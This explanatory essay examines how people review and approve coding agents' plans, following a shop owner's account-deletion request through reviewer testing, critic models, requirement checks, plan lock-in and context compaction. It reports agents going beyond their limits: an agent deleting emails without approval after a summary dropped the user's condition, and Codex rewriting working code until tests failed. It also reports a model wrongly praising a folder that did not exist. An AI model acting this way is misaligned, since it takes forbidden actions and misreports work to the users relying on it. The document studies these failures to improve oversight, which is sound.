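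This assumes that planted errors are as hard to see as real ones. Misreadings that came to light only after the agent had finished the work are a better source of planted errors than faults that reviewers caught in the team's earlier plans, because at least one reviewer is known to have missed each of them. The faults that reviewers caught tend to be easier to see, so planting them will make the team look better than it is. As in any experiment with misreadings, the colleague also has to find out first what the person who made the request wanted.

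Splitting 20 errors evenly among the four kinds of misreading gives five of each, which is too few to compare the scores. If the reviewers found none of the five omissions, their true detection rate for omissions could still be as high as 52%.

### Testing reviewers without tricking or shaming them

Psychologists who run such experiments usually hide the purpose until the end. Hall and colleagues had to, because their trick would have failed otherwise. Oertel and colleagues truthfully told participants the study was about code quality, efficiency and working with AI tools, but did not mention the search for faults, so that nobody would study the code unusually hard. They gave participants enough information to decide whether to take part, and afterwards explained the real aim and reassured them about their performance. Anthropic's testers knew they were being evaluated but not what for.

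These arrangements suit strangers who meet the experimenter once. Colleagues keep working together, so once one of them discovered a secret test, the others would learn about it too. They would then suspect that management had planted any odd line in a plan to catch them.

A team can announce the test: "From now until the end of the quarter, about one plan in ten will contain an error that Priya put there. You won't know which. Tell her if you'd rather not take part." This way nobody is deceived about the test. At one in ten, 20 planted errors require 200 plans, which five people reviewing four plans a week each would finish in ten weeks. Reviewers will read more carefully once they know about the test, so their score will probably be higher than it would be in normal work. If they still find only 8 of the 20 errors, they can't blame the test for the low score.

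The altered draft must never reach the agent as an approved plan. Claude Code starts editing as soon as the user approves, so the reviewers should read test drafts as documents, and Priya should pass on their decision. All plans should go this way during the test, because a separate route would reveal the altered ones. In Anthropic's study, the vendor changed only the text that testers saw, and no dangerous command could run. Priya tells the reviewer about the error straight after the decision and restores the original line before anything goes to the agent.

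Hall and colleagues offer a good model for asking reviewers what they noticed. They first asked people what they thought of the questionnaire, then whether anything had seemed strange, and only then showed them how it had been altered. A reviewer who says "I did wonder about line 6" noticed something but kept quiet, which is easier to fix than not noticing. In Wu's experiment, nine people described the swaps afterwards although they had not objected to any of their own. Hall and colleagues also made it easier to object by setting no time limit and promising not to judge anyone's opinions. People who noticed a reversal mostly thought they had misread the form. If a plan has an error in line 6, a note saying "not sure about line 6" should count as finding it, even if the reviewer couldn't explain what was wrong.

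The team should publish one score for the whole group, because individual scores would be hurtful and nearly meaningless. With four planted errors each, a reviewer who catches half of all errors in the long run has a 25% chance of finding only one and the same chance of finding three. A manager who ranked people by these scores would be ranking them mostly by luck. It also helps if Priya, who plants the errors, swaps roles with a reviewer halfway through, so that she also reviews plans and misses some errors.

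The shop owner might approve one plan a month, so she would need years to collect 20 results, and someone else would have to plant the errors. The question about what support staff can do is a more practical test for her. She can close the draft and answer it herself before she presses "Yes".

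## Checks that support the reviewer

The shop owner reviews her agent's plan alone, but software can do part of what a colleague would do. A second model can criticise the draft, the agent can ask questions before writing it, and a program can search the requirements for contradictions. The owner can also approve examples instead of prose, and the approval screen can require more than a click.

### A second model as critic

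In *Adversarial Review* (Qiu and Gill, 2026), two extra models check a coding agent's plan before the agent changes any code. The agent explores the project without editing it, then writes a plan covering the cause of the problem, the proposed fix, the alternatives it ruled out, the risks and the files it will change. A reviewer model criticises the plan, and a critic model examines that criticism, rejecting unfounded complaints and pointing out faults the reviewer missed. Both have the project's documentation and the related code in their context. They exchange text for up to five rounds, stopping when they agree, and the agent revises the plan only after they finish. If the reviewer finds no fault on first reading and the critic agrees at once, the agent goes straight on to the code. The two models then check the code in the same way.

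The agent fixed 75.2% of 500 reported problems from open-source projects with this procedure and 71.6% without any review. It fixed 18 more problems but used about 4.5 times as many tokens (the units of text by which companies usually price model use). Qiu and Gill scored only whether the final code passed hidden tests, so the gain could come from checking the plan, the code or both. They do not count the plan faults that the models caught. They also used the hidden tests to determine what was right, but in the shop only the owner can do that.

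Review by one other model may add little. On 105 short programming exercises, an agent solved 77% whether it worked unaided, criticised its own code or had one other model review it. With a reviewer and a critic, it solved 87%.

Two models can also agree too easily. When Qiu and Gill compared the pair's comments on 100 code changes with those of human reviewers, the pair did worse than a single reviewer model. In one case the critic found a real bug, the reviewer dismissed it without citing any code, and the critic dropped the point. Qiu and Gill then required the critic to label each objection as either backed by evidence or a concern, and the reviewer to answer every concern with code. After that change, the pair did better than any other method in the comparison, but the runs on the 500 problems did not use these rules.

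Criticism can also add unwanted work to a plan. In one task, the agent had to add a single option to a function that writes tables. During the plan check, the reviewer generated a question about what would happen if a user called the matching read function separately, and the critic did not reject it as irrelevant. The agent then added a new read function, removed an existing setting and failed the tests. Without review, it had passed them with a smaller change. In the shop, a reviewer model could generate a question about what happens when a customer regrets deleting the account. The agent might then add the restore screen, and the owner would mistake it for the result of careful review.

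A plan is prose, so no compiler or test suite can check it. The same is true of the instruction files that tell coding agents how to behave in a project, which Yang, He and Zhou (2026) studied in *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*. They collected 1,962 well-founded concerns that people had raised about changes to these files. They had three coding agents review the changes with access to the whole project, and counted a concern as found only if the agent made the same point. Of the 1,912 concerns they could test, OpenCode found 3.9%, Claude Code 3.2% and Codex 1.3%. Together the three found 6.9%.

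| What the human reviewer objected to | Concerns | Most that any one agent found |
| :-- | :-- | :-- |
| Something the agent needs is missing | 648 | 27 |
| A stated fact is wrong | 199 | 10 |
| A rule adds nothing of value | 146 | 1 |
| A command, path or link does not work | 134 | 9 |
| A rule should not exist, even if it is accurate | 98 | 5 |
| The text refers to something that never existed | 38 | 0 |

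Yang and colleagues conclude that agents do best where they can check a statement against the project, and worst where they have to judge whether a rule belongs there. The counts support this only loosely, because every agent missed more than nine in ten concerns of every kind. The first row is the most worrying for someone reviewing a plan, because people complained about missing material far more often than about anything else, and the best agent found 4% of those complaints.

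These scores probably understate how well a second model would critique a plan. Two people reviewing the same file would also raise different points, and an agent got no credit for a sound point that the people had missed. The agents ran their products' built-in review commands, and about a third of Codex's reviews were brief dismissals that did not engage with the file. Yang and colleagues cite a benchmark on program code, where a tool has more to check against, and single tools reached 20–32% on it.

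A second model does more harm by wrongly approving a plan than by missing a concern, because an owner who reads that the model found the plan sound may well check it less carefully herself. In one case, an instruction file described a folder that did not exist, and OpenCode praised the file for its correct folder structure.

### What a critic could find in the shop's draft

A critic model that sees only the request and the draft has no access to what the owner left unsaid, but it should still be able to point out where the draft specifies something the request left open. As a thought experiment to test this claim, suppose the critic in the shop example gets the owner's sentence, "Let customers delete their accounts", and the agent's twelve lines.

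The claim holds for the restore screen. The request does not mention restoring, so the critic can mark line 10 as the agent's own choice. It also holds for the deactivation, because the request has "delete" where line 6 has "deactivated". The critic can't determine which of the two the owner wants, but it can prompt her to choose.

For the false premise, the critic can mark the statement about invoices as unproven and list the lines that depend on it. To find out that the statement is wrong, it needs a copy of the database to try the deletion on. That test doesn't require knowing the owner's intent, so a second model with access to the project could help her most with this fault.

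The claim fails for the mailing service. Neither the request nor the draft mentions it, so the draft contains no choice for the critic to point to. A model that reads only these two texts can at best guess that an online shop sends newsletters and ask about them. If it can also read the project, it might find the code that passes addresses to the service.

The critic also has to be selective. Eleven of the shop's twelve lines go beyond the wording of the request, and a list of eleven choices would be as tiring as the plan itself. An instruction to the critic could read as follows, though nobody has tested it:

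> List each decision this plan makes about what people can do or what data we keep, if the request left that decision open. For each one, give an alternative the request would also allow. Do not suggest additions or judge whether the plan is good.

The last sentence is there because of the unwanted read function and the misplaced praise. For the shop, the list should contain only keeping the records, deactivating the account, hiding customers from the staff's search, and the restore screen. The owner can answer each in a sentence.

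### Questions before the draft

The agent could put the same choices to the owner before it writes anything. Agents can do this well when told to. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents incomplete versions of the client requests for 100 software jobs from the freelance site Upwork, each worth at least $4,000. Each agent had to question a simulated client, played by another model that knew the full requirements. In one run the agent then built the software, and in a separate run it answered questions about what the client wanted. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 87.5% on the questions, with half marks for partial answers, and its software passed every test on 67 of the 100 jobs.

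The agents in that study had explicit instructions to ask for clarification, and the simulated client could answer every question, which a real client may not be able to do.

Models that can decide when to stop asking clarifying questions tend to stop too early. In *ClarifyCodeBench* (2026), nearly all the models asked fewer questions than the unclear programming tasks required. Longer reasoning improved their code but did not lead to more questions. The models included Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2, which their makers have since replaced.

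*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared different kinds of gap in a request by taking 48 tasks with complete instructions and blurring or removing the goal, the context (such as which data source to use) or the constraints on what the agent may do, one at a time. When the goal was unclear, the task completion rate fell by 57 percentage points, and some agents stopped to ask. When the constraints were unclear, agents completed almost as many tasks as with full instructions, but the share of runs that respected the constraints fell by 73 points.

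Huang and colleagues then estimated what would have happened if every question from an agent had received a complete answer. The agents would have finished more of the unfinished work, but most of the broken constraints would have stayed broken. This is probably because an agent without a clear goal gets stuck, while an agent that lacks a rule can carry on without noticing. The measure is strict, since in half of these cases the researchers had removed the rule altogether, but users often leave rules out too. The shop owner never typed that she wanted to hold no personal data after a deletion, and the agent had everything it needed to build something without knowing that.

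The absence of questions is therefore weak evidence that a request was clear. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) sorts research agents' responses to an unclear query into three kinds: the agent asks, it states an assumption and continues, or it shows no sign of having noticed. A reviewer can sort drafts in the same way. If a one-line request produces a twelve-step plan with no questions and no stated assumptions, the agent has probably made decisions without noticing. A newer model may not ask more often. In Huang and colleagues' tests, how often an agent asked depended more on the harness, the software that gives the model its tools and context, than on the model.

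### Approving examples instead of prose

An agent can also find out what a person wants by showing them cases. *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022) introduced TiCoder, a research system that does this for small pieces of code. A language model writes several versions of the code and a number of tests, and the system runs every test on every version. It then shows the programmer the top-ranked test. She says whether the test matches what she wants, contradicts it, or uses an input the code should never receive. The system uses her answer to discard versions and rank the rest.

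*Intent Formalization* (2026) gives an example in which a programmer asks for code that finds the shared elements of two lists. She accepts one test and rejects another. Her rejection establishes that a shared element should appear only once in the result, which the request had not specified, so TiCoder drops the versions of the code that keep duplicates. TiCoder picks tests on which the versions disagree, because those are the most likely to expose a misreading.

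In the 2022 evaluation, the first test that TiCoder proposed matched the intended behaviour for 61% of the programming exercises in one collection and 73% in another. Within ten tests, it found a match for 87% and 96%. *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation* (2024) added a study of fifteen professional developers, who judged AI-written code correctly about twice as often with TiCoder as without it. They also reported less mental effort with TiCoder, and most preferred working with it.

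The study had only fifteen participants and used small exercises, and the models of that period were much weaker than today's. Its result is still interesting because Kaufman and Murali's programmers mostly missed the faulty assertion for almost the same shared-elements task. They would have had to invent an example to test the assertion, whereas TiCoder supplies one and the programmer only has to decide whether she wants the result. The two studies differ in too many ways for a direct comparison, but the contrast is some evidence for showing reviewers concrete cases rather than general rules.

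Researchers have not settled how many test cases to show the developer. *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (2025), a survey, suggests comparing targeted questions with approval of every test. Asking about every test interrupts the developer more, but asking only about doubtful ones misses any mistakes in the rest.

The method could also work for plans if the agent wrote several drafts. Some would probably erase the customer's record and others only mark it as deleted. The agent could then ask the owner, "After Ana deletes her account, her address is still in the customer table. Is that right?" The owner could answer without knowing any code. But the agent would ask only about points where the drafts differ. If all of them ignore the mailing service, Carla's case never comes up, and the owner has to raise it herself.

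### Contradictions and gaps in the requirements

Amazon added an automatic check of requirements to Kiro in May 2026 (SiliconANGLE, 2026). According to Kiro's *Requirements analysis*, a language model rewrites vague requirements into testable ones, then translates each into formal logic several times. If the translations are equivalent, the tool accepts the wording as clear. If they fall into a few distinct groups, the wording has more than one plausible meaning, and the tool asks the user about it. If they vary widely, somebody has to reword the requirement.

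A solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical statements can all be true together, then checks for contradictions and gaps. In one example for an order system, one rule puts an order on backorder when the goods are out of stock, while another forbids all backorders. A careful reader could see that conflict, but another is less obvious. If a customer cancels an order, gets a refund and then resubmits it, one rule requires the shop to fulfil the order if the goods are in stock, and another forbids fulfilling it because it was refunded. The solver also finds situations that no rule covers and generates sample behaviours that the requirements allow or forbid. A language model selects the surprising ones for the user to confirm, which is similar to what TiCoder does with tests.

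The tool presents each finding to the user as a question, which they answer by keeping or changing the requirement. For example, for a requirement to "remove the record", the tool asks whether to delete the record entirely or only hide it and keep it for audit. The shop owner needed to be asked this question but was not.

She would get it only if the check ran on her own word, "delete". Her request was ambiguous, but the agent resolved the ambiguity before she saw anything. The agent's line, "set the status to 'deactivated'", has one meaning, and the twelve lines are consistent with each other, so a search of the draft for ambiguity and contradiction would find little. She can get round this by adding her goal to the requirements before she starts the check. The check could then find a contradiction, because a rule that the shop keeps no personal data beyond what the law requires conflicts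 with a rule to keep every customer record.

In Kiro's own worked example, one of the original requirements was to remove a record on deletion, and another was to keep deleted records for audit. The rewriting stage resolved the conflict by marking the record as deleted instead of removing it. That is a reasonable reading given the audit rule, but it is the same substitution as in the shop's draft, and it happens in a stage that Kiro's makers describe as running behind the scenes. The user may even let a language model choose the answers to the questions, which leaves out the only person who knows what the answers should be. Kiro's makers accept that only the user can tell whether a specification captures the intent.

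The solver can raise false alarms too, because people rarely write down what everyone in a business knows. Unless a rule states that a customer can't cancel an order before placing it, the solver may report problems that could never occur. Kiro's makers add such background facts by asking the model for them repeatedly and keeping the ones that recur. They say this part needs the most improvement, and they publish no figures on how many faults the check finds in real projects.

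Kiro's current guide, *Analyze Requirements*, warns that the analysis takes minutes. When the analysis raises a question, the user can pick a suggested fix, type another answer or dismiss the question. The guide recommends the check for complex features, regulated fields and Quick Spec sessions, which produce requirements that nobody has approved. It says users can skip the check for small features they understand well.

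### Making approval slower

These aids don't help an owner who clicks "Yes" without looking at them, but designers can make that harder to do. Some of the measures listed in *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) are slight, such as an extra click or a disclaimer before an important decision. Cognitive forcing functions go further and require users to do some thinking before they can continue, for example by committing to their own judgement before seeing the machine's.

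The evidence on forcing functions is mixed. According to the summary in *AI Watchdog* (2026), they reduce uncritical acceptance more reliably than explanations do, at least in one-off decisions. Explanations also had no overall benefit for the programmers in Kaufman and Murali's study. But in an experiment where 373 participants predicted violence by psychiatric patients, three forcing functions failed to reduce the influence of the AI's recommendations. They were particularly ineffective for people who don't enjoy effortful thinking, who are presumably among those who need them most.

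Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tested the idea on AI-written plans. Their 214 participants did five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews or tidying up council meeting minutes. For each task they saw a plan and the text that followed from it, and rated how ready both were. Three of the plans each contained one planted fault: a wrong step, a missing step, or irrelevant extra steps. Before giving a final rating, one group had to pick a step and state what the AI must have assumed in choosing it. Another group had to name the most critical step and consider what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both, and a fourth just clicked "Proceed".

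The question about assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without adding to the participants' mental load. Asking both questions may have been useless or even harmful. This study comes closer to testing planted misreadings than the studies of everyday tasks or assertions, since a missing step is an omission and an irrelevant step is an addition. But the participants were judging someone else's request, and they could see the finished text, unlike a person approving a coding agent's plan.

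Participants found the what-if question more helpful, but the question about assumptions worked better, so a company that chose by asking its users would have picked the less effective one. Ghosh and colleagues cite earlier research in which people often found the most effective measures frustrating or cumbersome, and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) mentions early evidence that people may like a system less if it reduces their overreliance.

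A question that appears with every plan would probably lose its effect, as permission prompts did for Anthropic's testers, so it makes sense to ask it only about plans that change stored data or what customers can do. The choice of step also matters. If the shop owner picks line 11 and writes that the agent assumed she wants tests, she has answered the question without learning anything. If the tool picks line 6, she has to write something like "it assumed that closing the login is enough", and she will probably stop to consider whether it is. The tool could pick the step from a critic's list of choices that the request left open.

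## How approval makes the draft the goal

Suppose the shop owner approves the original twelve-step draft, in which the agent marks accounts as deactivated and keeps the customers' data. Before that, the standard for judging the draft was her request, "Let customers delete their accounts." Afterward, the agent builds what the draft describes, and anyone who checks the work will probably compare it with the draft. The approved draft has replaced her request as the standard for later work. This is lock-in, and it usually happens without anybody deciding that it should.

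### What remains of the request

The most abrupt case is an optional Claude Code setting that clears the planning conversation when the user approves the plan. This removes the owner's request from the agent's context, along with her answers to the agent's questions and any objections she typed in earlier rounds. Clearing is useful because planning fills the context with file listings and abandoned ideas. But in the shop's case, the only remaining traces of the request are a button's label and an email's wording. If the user hasn't named the session, Claude Code even generates its title from the approved plan.

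OpenAI's guide to execution plans requires each plan to be self-contained, so an agent may work from one for hours with only the project files beside it. The guide tells the planning agent to settle any ambiguity in the plan and explain the choice. It tells the executing agent to resolve any that remain by itself and not to ask the user for next steps. These instructions are sensible for a seven-hour run, but a question that the owner's request left open then reaches the executing agent already settled by the planning agent.

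The plan also begins with a statement of purpose, and at the end the agent compares the result with it. This doesn't reliably check the result against what the user wanted, because the agent normally writes the purpose itself and the template has no place for the user's own words. If the purpose says that customers can close their accounts and no longer log in, a shop that works this way will pass the comparison even if the user wanted something else.

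Even if the user never clears the conversation, the agent can gradually lose the original request. A model can take in only so much text, so when a session nears the limit, the agent software has the model summarise the work, discards the conversation and continues from the summary. This is called compaction. *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (2026) reproduces the compaction prompt used by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The model has to write a handoff summary for another model, covering progress so far, key decisions, constraints, user preferences and next steps. The prompt doesn't require it to copy the request word for word. But a plan saved as a file stays whole, and the agent can reopen it.

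Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, measured what such summaries lose. They had a model extract 269 constraints that users had stated before a compaction in 44 real coding sessions. Another model then judged whether each constraint was still in the next summary. The summaries had lost 6.2% of the requirements about what to build, 35.9% of the instructions about how to work, and 36.8% of the exclusions, which are things the user had told the agent not to do or touch. The researchers suspect that a model writing a summary keeps what it needs to continue, and it can continue without knowing what is forbidden. They did not measure how often a lost exclusion led to an unwanted change in these sessions.

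Models differ in how many rules they leave out of summaries. In a separate test with three rules against cheating on a programming task, Claude Opus 4.6 dropped about 0.5 rules per summary on average, while the older GPT-5.3-Codex dropped 2.7.

An approved plan is a poor backup record of what the owner ruled out, because a list of steps has no natural place for exclusions. If the owner had written "Don't build a way to restore deleted accounts", a correct plan would have had no restore screen. If a compaction then dropped her sentence, the agent would have a plan that didn't mention restoring accounts, and it might add the screen as a helpful extra.

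*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which a summary changed an agent's task. The user asked the agent to look through an inbox and suggest emails to delete, but not to act until told to. The agent deleted nothing in 100 sessions before its context was compacted into a summary. After compaction, it deleted emails without approval in 30 of the 100 sessions, following a message such as "continue". In 28 of those 30, the summary had lost the user's condition. One summary described the task as deleting promotional and spam emails, although the user had only asked for suggestions. When the researchers repeated the condition in the first message after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions. The agent ran on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model weaker than the leading commercial ones.

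### Helpers, tests and reviewers

Many systems divide the work among several models, and the later ones may never receive the user's request. *Understanding and Bridging the Planner-Coder Gap* (2025) describes the usual arrangement for writing code. A planner turns the user's input into requirements, then into coding steps, and a second model writes the program from those. Information can be lost at each conversion.

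Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had a model read the full records of 95 failed runs, mostly by teams of agents answering research questions. In ten runs, the error began in the messages agents used to set the goal when handing work to each other. Some managing agents passed on a garbled task or a different one, so the agents below them never saw the real question. In 72% of all 95 runs, evidence contradicting the error appeared before the end, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. The study covers only failed runs, so it can't show how often handoffs go wrong.

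Tests can also inherit a misreading, as those in line 11 of the shop's draft would. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) measured a similar effect in programs that contain a bug. Models given the buggy version wrote far more tests that pass on the buggy program and fail on the corrected one than models given the corrected version. Only about 3% of the tests written from buggy code exposed the bug by failing on the buggy program and passing on the corrected one.

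Sion and April (2026) explain in *Who Verifies the Builder?* why more checking of this kind doesn't help. Code and tests based on the same interpretation can agree with each other and both be wrong. Checking a program against its specification can show whether they match, but not whether the specification describes what the user wanted. *Intent Formalization* argues that only the user can determine this.

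Sion and April also tested whether a more independent checker does better, by planting 46 faults in three small programs. A fresh verifier, which started without the builder's conversation, found more of them than the builder's own tests did. A verifier running on another company's model found no more than the first. The fresh verifiers also pointed out ambiguities in the specifications, which gives the user a chance to correct them. But all of them worked from the specification, and a fresh reader of the shop's draft would see nothing ambiguous in "set the status to 'deactivated'".

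### The user's name on the agent's choices

Before approval, the deactivation was the agent's guess. Afterwards, a colleague who looks up why the shop keeps deleted customers' addresses finds a document the owner approved, and would reasonably conclude that she wanted it that way. A developer who doubts the design has less reason to speak up. The owner may even defend it, since people often give reasons for choices they never made.

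Models probably respond to such labels too, although no study seems to have tested the words "approved by the user". *Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) cites an experiment with trivia questions in which adding a note from a "verified source" that backed a wrong answer turned 45–88% of correct answers into wrong ones in seven of eight models. It also cites a study in which phrases such as "CEO requires" influenced models more than placing an instruction in the system message, which is supposed to rank highest.

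The approved document can outlast the task. Spec Kit and Kiro keep their files in the project, where later agents can read them. In *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, Ghimire and Damian (2026) studied the files that developers write to tell agents about a project, which agents generally treat as true. They checked 184 rules about which parts of a program may use which others. The code already broke 33 of the rules when they were written, and nearly all of those stayed broken. They think such rules often describe the system a team would like to have. If the shop's specification stays in the project, an agent that builds a marketing report next year could take "keep every customer record" for company policy.

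### How much of the error later checks can remove

Suppose an agent misreads the intent in 20 of 100 jobs, and the reviewers catch half of the faulty drafts and get them corrected. Ten jobs then go ahead with the wrong goal. The 20% error rate is hypothetical, but half is about what the programmers in Kaufman and Murali's study achieved with one-line specifications.

The agent will also make ordinary mistakes while building. Suppose 16 of the finished jobs depart from their specifications, each later check against the specification catches half of the remaining departures, and the team fixes every departure caught.

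| After this stage | Jobs with the wrong goal | Jobs that depart from the specification |
| :-- | :-- | :-- |
| The agent writes the drafts | 20 | not yet built |
| Reviewers check the drafts | 10 | not yet built |
| The agent builds | 10 | 16 |
| The agent runs tests based on the specification | 10 | 8 |
| A second model compares the work with the specification | 10 | 4 |
| A colleague compares the work with the specification | 10 | 2 |
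| The person who made the request checks the result against it | 5 | 2 |

After the colleague's check, 98 of 100 jobs match their specifications, so everyone involved has reason to trust the process. But 10 of the 100 still have the wrong goal. More checks against the specifications would reduce the 2 mismatches but not the 10 wrong goals. One check against the request would halve the number of wrong goals, even though it is no better at finding faults than the other checks.

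In general, if agents misread a share *m* of requests, reviewers catch a share *d* of the faulty drafts, and a later check against the request catches a share *e* of what is left, the share of jobs that end with the wrong goal is

*m* × (1 − *d*) × (1 − *e*)

The quality and number of the checks against the specification don't appear in the formula.

A colleague who knows data-protection law might still object to deactivating customer records, whatever the specification says. Building can also expose a false premise, because the agent has to work with the real system. It wouldn't in the shop example, where the agent wrongly believes that deleting a customer record destroys the invoices. Its plan never deletes a record, so building it wouldn't test that belief.

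The drop from 10 to 5 is also optimistic if the same person does both checks, because it assumes that the owner catches half of what she missed the first time. Suppose instead that half of all misreadings are obvious to her and the other half are invisible. Her first review catches all the obvious ones, a second review of the same text catches nothing more, and the figure stays at 10. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) makes the same argument about models. Two checkers that each miss half of the errors will together miss a quarter if their misses are unrelated, but still half if they miss the same errors. The owner's second check is therefore most useful when she looks at something different, such as the working shop instead of a list of steps.

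### When the plan and the request conflict

In the cases so far, the request was missing or ignored. No published experiment seems to have tested which text an agent follows when it has both the request and a plan the user approved, and the two disagree. The nearest studies test conflicts between other texts.

In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) built 40 small projects. In each, the instruction file, which agents read at the start of a session, called for one convention while all the existing code used another, such as a different command for reporting messages. Claude Code and Codex then added a feature to each project, and they followed the file in 90.1% of their choices. Claude Code pointed out the mismatch at the end of 79 of its 80 runs but still mostly followed the file. Codex pointed it out in two of its 80 runs. In 20 runs, Codex rewrote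 working code to match the file, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those.

Xu and Wu then added one sentence to the user's own instruction file, telling the agents to follow the existing code when it disagreed with the documentation and to report each inconsistency. The share of choices that followed the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%. No agent rewrote existing code, and both agents reported conflicts in all 160 runs.

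Xu and Wu's explanation is that agent software gives the model the instruction file as an instruction, but code as the output of a tool. Companies train models to rank tool output lower so that hostile text in a file or web page can't take over the agent. Xu and Wu did not vary how the file reached the model, so this remains an inference, though the effect of the added sentence fits it. If they are right, the weight a model gives a plan depends on how the software delivers it. The owner's message should outrank a plan that the agent opens from disk, provided the message is still in the context. If the software inserts the plan as an instruction, the two have similar standing.

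The order of conflicting instructions may matter. Laddha and colleagues gave 14 downloadable models short tasks with instructions that no reply could satisfy together. When two conflicting instructions were in the same message, the models followed the first in 72% to 95% of the replies that followed either one, depending on the model and whether it reasoned at length first. When the instructions were in separate messages, that share was only 23% to 63%, and the later instruction was followed more often in 16 of the 26 set-ups. An approved plan comes after the request, so many of these models would tend to follow the plan where the two conflict. A keyword search found signs that the model had noticed the conflict in at most 2.92% of the replies.

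The commercial agents in Xu and Wu's study are closer to what the shop owner uses. One of them reported nearly every conflict, but it did so in its last message, after it had written the code. It is safest for her to assume that if a plan contradicts her request, the agent will follow the plan and may mention the contradiction afterwards.

### Reasons to hold the agent to the draft

Much of what people want from an approval step depends on lock-in, so it isn't simply a defect. An owner who approved twelve steps can object to a thirteenth. If something breaks, the shop can look up what the agent had permission to do and who gave it. Several agents working at once need a common text, and a reviewing model needs a separate document to compare the code with. *The Specification as Quality Gate* points out that without one, a reviewer can only check the code against itself.

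A fixed plan can also keep an agent on course. In *From Plan to Action*, Hirzel and Jabbarvand (2026) analysed 21,120 runs in which agents tried to repair reported software problems under eight variations of a plan. Agents given the standard plan solved a larger share of the problems, and reminding them of it periodically reduced departures from it and could improve the results further. A poor plan was worse than no plan. These plans guided repair work and did not describe features that a user had approved, but both results probably carry over. If an approved plan is wrong, an agent that follows it closely will build the wrong thing.

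Some developers go further and treat the specification as the lasting product. *Bootstrapping Coding Agents* (2026) describes a 926-word specification that serves as the stable record of a coding agent, and advises keeping such documents under 1,500 words or 15 minutes of reading. It suggests finding ambiguities by giving the text to two engineers or two models and comparing what they build. This is a good test of clarity, but for the shop, both would build deactivation, and their agreement could make the specification look better than it is.

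Lock-in does the most harm when the approved text is wrong and the team relies on going back to it. In 56 of the 95 failed runs that Wang, Wen and colleagues examined, the fault was in a plan or a policy, so restoring the agent to an earlier state would only have repeated it. Restarting a stuck agent from the approved plan likewise repeats any fault in that plan. Lock-in also works poorly for people who discover what they want by looking at results, as Peter Steinberger does with visual work. They deliberately give the agent few details, so its first draft contains mostly its own ideas.

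Much of the disagreement goes away if the approval fixes the limits on what the agent may do but not what counts as a finished job. The limits should hold even when the plan is wrong. If the agent discovers halfway through that invoices survive the deletion of a customer record, the owner wants it to stop and tell her, not start deleting customers. The limits protect her because she has authority over her shop, whether or not she read the draft carefully.

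The approved text should define success only if someone who knows the intent has actually checked it. That is a fair assumption when the owner has tested a one-page draft with her own examples, or when a change is so routine that the plan can hardly differ from the request. It is a bad assumption when someone approves a long plan in 40 seconds, when the approving engineer never spoke to the customer, or when nobody involved knows the system well. In those cases the team should treat the plan as permission to try something and judge the result by the request.

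### Keeping the request in use

The easiest safeguard is to copy the request word for word into the plan file, above the first step, along with the owner's answers to the agent's questions, her corrections and her three examples. These convey as much of her intent as the request's first sentence. The agent's paraphrase isn't enough, because "let customers close their accounts" already contains the misreading. Any helper agent, test writer or colleague who receives the plan then receives the request too. Putting the request first may also help a little with models that favour the first of two conflicting lines.

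Wang, Zhang and colleagues provide some evidence for keeping the user's words separate. The summaries they tested kept only 17% of the users' constraints on average. When a separate program extracted the constraints and attached them to the summary after each compaction, over 90% survived. The closest the owner can come to this is to add a line to the project's instruction file telling the agent to reread the request at the top of the plan before each new step. She should remove the line when the job is done, or later agents will keep following it.

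The agent also needs to know what to do about a conflict, and the wording matters. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) tested a sentence that gave a set of instruction documents "absolute and total precedence". Results varied by model and by type of conflict, and in a small model some kinds of compliance fell. In another result, a model had usually refused irreversible actions that the user had forbidden, such as deleting accounts. With the sentence added, it went ahead in the great majority of runs. Nobody should therefore tell an agent that the approved plan overrides everything else. Giving the request absolute precedence would be risky too, since an agent could take "delete their accounts" as permission to erase live data. An untested alternative is to make the agent stop:

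> The text above is my request, in my own words. The steps below are your proposal. If a step conflicts with my request, or if you find that a reason in the plan is wrong, stop and tell me before you continue. Ask before adding anything outside these steps.

The owner can also keep the agent's choices from turning into hers. OpenAI's template for execution plans has a decision log that lists each decision with its reason, date, and author. For the shop, an entry might read "Keep every customer record. Reason: deleting a record also deletes its invoices. Author: agent." Approving the plan shouldn't change the author listed in the log. The marks from the review of the draft serve the same purpose. Lines marked "chosen" or "inferred" stay open to revision, and lines marked "asked for" belong to the owner. The agent must still ask before changing an open line, but a later reviewer can see that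 the line needs checking against the request, and the owner can correct it without seeming to go back on a decision.

The last safeguard is to test the finished work against the examples of Ana, Ben and Carla, which the owner wrote before she saw the draft. She can use a model in a fresh session to help, giving it the request and the examples but not the plan, so that it can't adopt the plan's reading of "delete".

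She should do some of the checking herself. Her example for Ana requires that nobody at the shop can find the customer's name. If she creates a test customer called Ana, deletes the account and searches for Ana in the staff's customer search, the example will appear to succeed, because line 8 hides deactivated customers there. She needs to look in the database itself, or ask the fresh session to list every table that still contains Ana's email address. For Ben, she places a test order before deleting the account and then looks for the invoice. For Carla, she signs up for the newsletter with a spare address of her own, deletes the account and opens the subscriber list at the mailing service, which none of the agent's tests would have accessed.

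## Departures from the approved plan and changes to it

Once the shop owner has approved a plan, she will probably expect the agent to carry it out. The agent may instead skip a step or add one of its own. It may also learn halfway through that a reason given in the plan is wrong, in which case following the plan would be a mistake.

### Reading the plan in place of the work

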